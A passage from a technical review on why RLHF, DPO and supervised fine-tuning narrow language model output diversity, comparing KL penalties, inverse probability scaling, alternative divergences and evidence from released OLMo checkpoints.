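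With a KL penalty, the changes between successive policies stayed bounded, even in runs that over-optimized the reward model because β was too small. With an entropy bonus, the changes grew during training, even though these runs used lower learning rates. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, limiting each update with a clipping range as small as 0.0001 didn't prevent this growth. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the objective caused the instability. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, which pulls the policy back. An entropy bonus doesn't do this because it rewards responses for being improbable.

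They tested this by reversing the sign of the bonus, so that training penalized entropy. The 1-billion-parameter model then stayed stable at a learning rate that had previously made it over-optimize. But no coefficient they tried gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model a stable improvement. They ran each setting only once.

These comparisons show that the two objectives lead the same optimizer along different paths, but not whether either policy reached its optimum. The failures were cases of over-optimization in which entropy tended to rise, but the measurement could also help to explain a loss of diversity. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. If 100 updates each move a policy by 0.0001 nats in the same direction, the total KL divergence is therefore about 1 nat. If the updates go in random directions, it is only about 0.01 nats. Comparing the size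 of individual updates with the total movement could help to distinguish a steady push towards a narrow policy from random drift.

### Supervised training on samples from the optimum

Supervised training can aim at the same optimum as reinforcement learning by a different path. GX-Chen and colleagues show that

gradient of KL(opt ‖ π) = −E[gradient of log π(y)], with y drawn from the optimum

Training a model to imitate samples from the optimum therefore minimizes KL(opt ‖ π) without a policy gradient. This removes frequency feedback because the optimum sets how often each answer appears in the training data. Common answers still appear more often than rare ones, but their frequency doesn't increase as the model learns to give them.

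Sampling from the optimum is generally hard, and GX-Chen and colleagues call the exact method intractable. They interpret algorithms such as STaR and RAFT, which generate responses and train the model to imitate the high-scoring ones, as approximations to the exact method. Best-of-n sampling can also supply the training data, since its distribution is close to the reward-KL frontier when scores are roughly normal. With verifiable rewards and a small β, the reference policy's correct responses are enough.

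Huang and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment with their ARMOR method, which adds one correct response from the reference policy to each group of training responses. The added responses follow the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which is the optimum as β goes to zero. Adding them prevented a drop in accuracy that a KL penalty had not prevented. But the rest of each group still came from the current policy, so the experiment mixes the two kinds of training, and accuracy doesn't measure how many correct solutions the model retained.

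Zhao and colleagues came closer to the full comparison in a small infilling experiment. A policy trained with DPG on exact samples from the target ended nearer to the target than one trained with PPO, but they didn't report how diverse the two policies were.

Supervised training also has biases. A finite dataset leaves out some rare answers, and a model that can't represent the optimum may spread probability over wrong answers to cover all the correct ones. If the supervised policy is more diverse than the reinforcement learning policy, the difference could therefore come from limits on what the model can represent instead of the training path. Comparing the two policies' J also helps here. If the reinforcement learning policy is narrower and has the lower J, training missed a better policy that the model can represent. If it has the higher J, the objective favors the narrower of the two.

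### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues change both the path training takes and its target. Their method, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each response's reward by the fraction of responses in the group with the same answer. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains one correct answer 12 times, another correct answer 3 times, and a wrong answer once. With the usual reward of 1 for each correct response, the two correct answers earn totals of 12 and 3. After scaling, each response with the common correct answer earns 16/12 and each with the rarer one earns 16/3, so both totals are 16.

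With exact probabilities, Sinha and colleagues show that each logit changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all rewards)

The rate is zero when every probability is proportional to its reward. Suppose there are only two possible answers, both correct and both earning a reward of 1. A policy that splits 99.9% to 0.1% between them returns to 90/10 in about 2.5 units of time. The same recovery took about 870 units with the ordinary gradient, a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and an evenly split optimum. In practice the recovery would be slower, because a group of 16 sampled answers rarely includes one with a probability of 0.1%.

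On the HypoSpace reasoning problems, the method raised the share of valid answers that the trained model found from 16% to 44% for causal problems, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 61% for logical expressions. These are averages over five runs.

The results on the causal problems depended strongly on the number of responses per group. To avoid extreme rewards, Sinha and colleagues set a minimum for the frequency by which they divide:

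| Responses per group | Minimum 0.01 | Minimum 0.1 | Minimum 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 41.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| 32 | 32.1% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% |

In a group of four, any answer that appears has a frequency of at least 0.25, so none of the minimums applies and all three results are the same. With groups this small, the method did little better than standard GRPO. Larger groups usually helped, but with a minimum of 0.2, the share was 44% for groups of 16, 26% for groups of 32 and 42% for groups of 64. Sinha and colleagues describe a tradeoff between bias and variance, which doesn't by itself explain why the share fell so far and then recovered.

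The improvement has two possible causes. The method counteracts frequency feedback, which would help if training was overshooting. With verifiable rewards, it also replaces a target that keeps the reference policy's proportions with one that gives every valid answer the same probability. The new target would help even if GRPO had reached its optimum, as long as the untrained model strongly favored some answers.

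A researcher could isolate the first effect by using the natural policy gradient, which removes the advantage of frequent answers without moving the optimum. With β = 0.1, it would bring the policy in the two-answer example back to 90/10 in about 11 units of time instead of 870. If it preserved more diversity than the ordinary gradient at the same reward, β and reference policy, the difference would have to come from the path taken in training.

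Inverse probability scaling also depends on recognizing when two responses give the same answer. If each long chat response counts as a separate answer, every response has a frequency of 1/16 in a group of 16. All rewards then grow by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that factor. Applying the method to chat would require another model to sort the responses into kinds. Even then, the policy could lose the variety within each kind. In the grid with two equally rewarded outcomes, the method kept both, but Sinha and colleagues report that the policy reached each by only some of the possible paths.

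The same ambiguity affects *uniform-correct optimization*, which aims to give every correct answer the same probability. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the standard optimum keeps that ratio. A policy trained towards a uniform target can therefore be more diverse than one that reaches the standard optimum exactly.

### Other divergences

Researchers also try to preserve diversity by replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance, which can mean either of two changes. The first is to replace the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues did for DPO in 2023 (cited by GX-Chen and colleagues). Changing this penalty generally changes the optimum, as the earlier formula for the forward KL penalty shows.

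The second keeps the optimum as the target but measures the policy's distance from it differently. Ordinary reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ opt), while supervised training on samples from the optimum minimizes KL(opt ‖ π). Both distances are zero at the optimum, but if the model can't represent it, minimizing one may produce a very different policy from minimizing the other.

Dymetman's case with five responses shows how large the difference can be. At β = 0.05, the optimum keeps all three correct responses in their reference proportions and almost never gives a wrong one. Suppose the model can represent only the narrow policy, which is right 98% of the time, and the broad one, which is right 93% of the time:

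| | KL(π ‖ opt), nats | KL(opt ‖ π), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow policy | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Broad policy | 1.15 | 0.07 |

The first distance favors the narrow policy because it makes fewer mistakes, while the second strongly favors the broad one because it covers all the correct answers. If switching from the first distance to the second restores diversity, the optimum can't have been the cause, because it stayed the same. The cause could still be the policy-class limit or the optimization gap, since the switch also changes the optimizer's gradients.

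GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, reinforcement learning with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing KL(target ‖ π) for any fixed target. The higher number of distinct answers from the forward-KL version of MARA is therefore not evidence that minimizing this divergence has the benefits usually claimed for it.

### Designs that would separate the explanations

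The clearest experiments keep the optimum fixed and change something that should matter only if training misses it. One such experiment multiplies the rewards and β by the same factor. The optimum stays the same because it depends only on their ratio, but every gradient grows by that factor. With plain gradient ascent, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate. In the earlier model of random drift, a step size of 0.01 and a β of 0.01 keep the policy near an even split between two correct answers. With the same step size but rewards and β ten times as large, the policy is most likely to favor one answer by about 22,000 to 1.

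Most language models, however, train with Adam, which rescales updates and so cancels most of the increase. The policy should then stay about the same under either account. A large difference would suggest that the implementation is responsible, for example because it normalizes the rewards but not the penalty. With Adam, directly varying the learning rate or the number of responses per update is a better test of drift.

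Another experiment trains from two different starting policies, with the same reward, β and reference policy. One starting policy is accurate and diverse, perhaps because it learned from samples of the optimum, and the other has already collapsed. If the optimum is narrow, the diverse policy should narrow and its J should rise. If the optimum is broad, the diverse policy should stay broad unless drift narrows it, in which case J should fall. The collapsed policy is less informative, since it may stay narrow only because it rarely produces other answers. If it does broaden, it had been narrower than the optimum.

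A third design compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on samples from the optimum. The two policies should have the same average reward, since a policy with lower reward may be more diverse only because training changed it less. If reinforcement learning gives the less diverse policy at equal reward, the optimum alone can't explain its lower diversity.

| Change | Prediction if training reaches a narrow optimum | Prediction if training overshoots | Closest published experiment |
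|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply rewards and β by the same factor | No change in diversity | Less diversity with plain gradient ascent; little change with Adam | None known |
| Start from an accurate, diverse policy | The policy narrows and J rises | The policy stays broader, or narrows while J falls | Dymetman's toy model |
| Give all good answers the same reward | Good answers return to their reference proportions | Good answers still lose variety | Tasks with equal rewards from the start, but none known with a reward model |
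| Replace reinforcement learning with supervised training on the optimum's samples, at equal reward | Similar diversity | More diversity after supervised training | Zhao and colleagues' small models, without matched rewards |

Nobody appears to have run any of these designs on a large chat model with a learned reward model. Supervised training is probably the most practical comparison, as long as β is large enough for rejection sampling to work. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 and β = 0.1, rejection sampling keeps one response in 400, so collecting 10,000 samples requires generating 4 million responses. At a much smaller β, the researcher would have to use best-of-n samples instead and compare them with a reinforcement learning policy at the same average reward.

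## Observations of released models and complete training pipelines

A chat model usually goes through several stages of training, and some developers publish the model after each one. Researchers can sample from these checkpoints to find when diversity disappears, but they can rarely tell why, because each stage changes the data, objective and algorithm at once. Some comparisons still rule out particular explanations.

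### Before and after RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared two stages of the same model. The researchers first used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) to train LLaMA 7B to imitate existing summaries of Reddit posts. The resulting model was the reference policy. They then trained this model with PPO against a reward model at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model.

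RLHF greatly reduced both the variety of word sequences and the average difference in meaning between summaries of the same post. A third measure, which counts how often summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

To see whether a stronger penalty would preserve diversity, Kirk and colleagues repeated the training with values of β from 0.01 to 1. A larger β made the summaries less diverse and generally worse.

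The policy trained at β = 1 was less diverse than the one trained at 0.05, which was already much less diverse than the SFT model. This is hard to reconcile with a sharp optimum. If the scores for each post are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 1, the optimum at β = 1 is only 0.5 nats from the SFT model for a whole summary, so the two should be almost equally diverse. Most of the β = 1 policy's loss of diversity must then be excess concentration. The policy-class limit can't explain it either, because the model family includes the SFT model, which is only 0.5 nats from the optimum. A larger σ would make the optimum sharper, but raising β should still bring the optimum closer to the SFT model.

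The result doesn't fit the usual mechanisms of overshoot, though, because a stronger penalty should limit both frequency feedback and random drift. The drop in quality suggests that training at large β was unstable, or that the software applied a faulty penalty, as happens when the K3 estimator is part of the reward.

Kirk and colleagues suspect that they saw no clear loss of diversity on general instructions because their measures suit short texts better than long ones. Another possible explanation is that the SFT model's outputs already had little diversity, since it was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, an instruction-following OpenAI model.

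### Diversity lost in supervised fine-tuning

Studies that included the pretrained model found that SFT caused the largest loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues state in their slides that SFT models don't lose diversity, citing Kirk and colleagues, but that earlier study compared RLHF with SFT, not SFT with the pretrained model.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten responses per prompt from four published stages of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave the responses to a separate language model one after another and measured how hard the last one was for it to predict, in bits per byte. If responses resemble each other, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score also includes a factor that penalizes incoherent text.

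| Prompts | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total drop in diversity on general instructions and 63% on NoveltyBench. These shares may be too high, because the pretrained model received the bare prompt while the others received it in a chat format. A pretrained model may not answer a bare prompt, and fluent text that doesn't answer it can still raise the diversity score.

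*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows three training paths of the newer Olmo 3 7B across 15 tasks. The Think path trains the model to reason before it answers, and the Instruct path trains it to answer directly. The RL-Zero path skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the pretrained model. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

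| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's SFT data came from only two other models, while the Instruct model's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT and recovered a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost, so SFT can increase diversity as well as reduce it.

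We would expect this from a method that imitates its data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in collision probability between a model and the distribution it imitates is at most the square root of KL(target ‖ model). A model within 0.01 nats of its target therefore has a collision probability within 0.1 of the target's. In their experiments with computer programs, some models started out less diverse than human programmers and others more diverse. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved both groups towards the human level.

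Neither account of RLHF explains a loss of diversity during SFT, which involves no reward, no KL penalty and no sampling from the policy. The loss still matters for RLHF because a narrow SFT model makes the RLHF optimum narrow too. Anyone who compares only a pretrained model with the finished chat model may blame RLHF for a loss that mostly happened before RLHF began.

The RL-Zero models lost little diversity even without a KL penalty, but on grade-school mathematics, at least, this may be because training changed the model very little. These models answered 50% to 61% of the problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the pretrained model.

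Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely and turns an 80/20 choice between two tokens into about 91/9. The optimum describes sampling at a temperature of 1, so their percentages can't be compared directly with its diversity.

Different measures of diversity can even change in opposite directions. On story prompts, the Think model's wording became more varied (its score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80), while its stories became more similar in meaning (its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

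### DPO compared with PPO

DPO could help separate the two explanations because it has the same nominal optimum as RLHF with the same β and reference policy. This holds if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons cover the relevant responses. But DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so an answer doesn't get more updates as the policy produces it more often. If every answer has its own logit, each DPO update raises the preferred answer's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, however rare either answer is. DPO therefore removes frequency feedback and the loop in which sampling noise changes the next round of samples.

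If PPO lost more diversity than DPO at the same average reward, the likely cause would be on-policy sampling. Similar losses would be consistent with a sharp optimum, but also with both methods overfitting the same comparisons. DPO could also lose more diversity than PPO if it overfits single recorded choices more than the reward model does. To predict a 99% preference for one response over another at β = 0.1, DPO has to change the log ratio of their probabilities by 46 nats. A reward model that predicts a weaker preference would give PPO a less extreme target.

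Comparing DPO and PPO runs at the same β may not be fair. Suppose people prefer A to B by 75/25, and a DPO run at β = 0.1 stops when its implied preference is 60/40. Its effective β on that pair is 0.27, while a PPO run with the same nominal β might have reached 0.1 or lower. A fair comparison would need to match the runs on reward or effective β, as well as on data and starting model.

The Olmo models don't provide such a comparison because their developers applied DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other, with different data. How much diversity a stage removes also depends on how much the earlier stages left. DPO removed 23% of the pretrained model's diversity on the Instruct path but only 4% on the Think path. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to SFT having already narrowed the Think model, although the two sets of preference data also differed.

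Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF on questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered two actions that expressed opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, and training always favored the same side. Both methods made the favored side increasingly dominant, but the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable because the models were different.

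In Dierking and colleagues' RLHF runs, each question had only two possible answers, so they could calculate the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly, which rules out random drift. The side favored by the reward came to dominate even when the original model leaned the other way. Frequency feedback can't explain that reversal, since it helps the answer that is already more common. The reward gap must have driven it, as in the sharp-optimum account. But their training data contained unanimous preferences for one side, so the experiment shows that a large gap can have this effect, but not how large the gaps are in ordinary preference data.

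### Prompts with no preferred answer

When a user asks for a coin flip, a random number or a name for a character, no answer deserves a higher score than the others. If the reward model gives them all the same score, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for these answers at every β. But in an example from the slides by Slocum and colleagues, where the prompt asks for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member, the doctor is called Amelia in all three sample stories.

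This could happen in several ways. The SFT model may already have favored the name. Training may have narrowed the choice even though all names scored the same. The reward model may spuriously score the name higher, perhaps because of the typicality bias in human ratings. Or the model may have learned the habit on other prompts.

A researcher with access to the models could test for a spurious preference by changing only the answer and scoring both versions. Suppose the reference policy outputs heads 60% of the time and the trained policy outputs it 99% of the time. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would reach 99% only if heads scored 0.21 higher than tails. If the measured gap is 0.02, the optimal policy outputs heads 69% of the time, and the rest of the shift is excess concentration or comes from other prompts.

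The model could well be showing a habit it learned on other prompts, because training may include few requests for random choices. Dierking and colleagues found that training on some topics shifted the model's answers just as strongly on two topics they had left out, work and family. The shift also appeared when the model answered in its own words, although it was trained only on multiple-choice questions. Kirk and colleagues found a milder effect of this sort, in which RLHF made summaries of different posts somewhat more alike. In such cases, knowing the optimum for the tested prompt does little to explain the cause, because neither the reward nor the KL penalty acted on that prompt.

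Simulating survey answers is a related case, since the model should reproduce a range of opinions instead of choosing the best one. In an experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on real answers brought all four models close to the human level of repetition on all three surveys. The models could therefore represent roughly the human amount of variety, so the policy-class limit probably doesn't explain why three of them gave such repetitive answers before fine-tuning.

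### Verifiable rewards and success over many attempts

With verifiable rewards, all correct answers earn the same reward, so if a trained model gives fewer kinds of correct answers on its training prompts, differences in reward can't be the reason. This doesn't hold if developers also reward format, or if a length limit cuts off long solutions before they reach the answer.

Much of the evidence for such a loss uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, cite several studies in which training with verifiable rewards improved first-attempt accuracy but reduced pass@k for large k. They attribute this to frequency feedback and sampling noise, which the objective doesn't counteract when there is no KL penalty. In their toy experiment, training drove the policy to a single correct answer even when all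 the correct answers started out equally likely, and which answer it settled on was arbitrary, as expected from random drift.

However, losing variety among the correct answers to a problem doesn't by itself lower pass@k. If the model solves a problem with probability m, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

which doesn't depend on how many different correct answers there are. A model that always gives the same correct answer has a pass@k of 100%. For the average to fall, the success rate has to fall on some problems. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves six of them every time and the other four never. Its average success on the first attempt rises from 10% to 60%, but its pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 60%.

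Narrowing can lower pass@k indirectly. A model might drop one of two methods that both work on the training problems, then fail on new problems that need the dropped method. At the optimum, the success rate on every training problem is at least as high as the reference policy's, so pass@k on those problems can't be lower for any k. A fall in pass@k on the training problems would therefore show that training missed the optimum, while a fall on new problems shows only that the changes generalized badly.

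Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning reduces the range of problems a model can solve. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that pretrained models do better than those trained with reinforcement learning when both get many attempts. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite at 32 attempts, after training two sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO. The paper also measured diversity more directly, using GPT-5.2 to sort the correct solutions by mathematical approach. GPT-5.2's judgments agreed with human labels on 85% of test pairs.

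| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |

Both models solved more problems in 32 attempts while using fewer approaches. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because the pretrained model might still catch up if given a few hundred attempts. It also confirms that pass@k can rise even when diversity falls.

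The count of approaches is the better evidence for excess concentration because it includes only correct solutions. When correct solutions earn equal rewards, the objective doesn't favor a narrower mixture of approaches on the training prompts, with or without a KL penalty. The remaining explanations for the concentration are the path of training, the limits of the policy class, or generalization from other problems.

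Some of the diversity loss that broader measures detect is only the removal of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in the Olmo 3 models again using only correct outputs. More than 80% of the decline remained on a test of following precise instructions, about 60% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one of two programming tests. These figures cover the whole pipeline, including SFT, so we can't tell from them how much reinforcement learning contributed. A researcher could also use the published checkpoints to compare the final stage's KL divergence on each training prompt with the ceiling for verifiable rewards.

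### What outsiders cannot calculate

For most deployed models, the developer doesn't publish the reward model, β or the reference policy, so outsiders can't calculate the optimum. Suppose a chat model gives a character the same name 95% of the time. The reference policy may already have done so. Or it may have used the name half the time, and a reward gap of 0.15 at β = 0.05 raised that to 95%. Or the name may have had no reward advantage, and training overshot. Samples from the finished model would look the same in all three cases.

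Olmo 3's checkpoints are open, but its final training stage used no KL penalty, so the objective doesn't define a single best distribution over correct answers. AlpacaFarm, a research project by Dubois and colleagues (2023), is more useful because it released the SFT model, the reward model and the RLHF policy that Kirk and colleagues used for their tests on general instructions. With these three models and the value of β from training, a researcher could score the policy's responses and run the consistency check on a complete RLHF pipeline.
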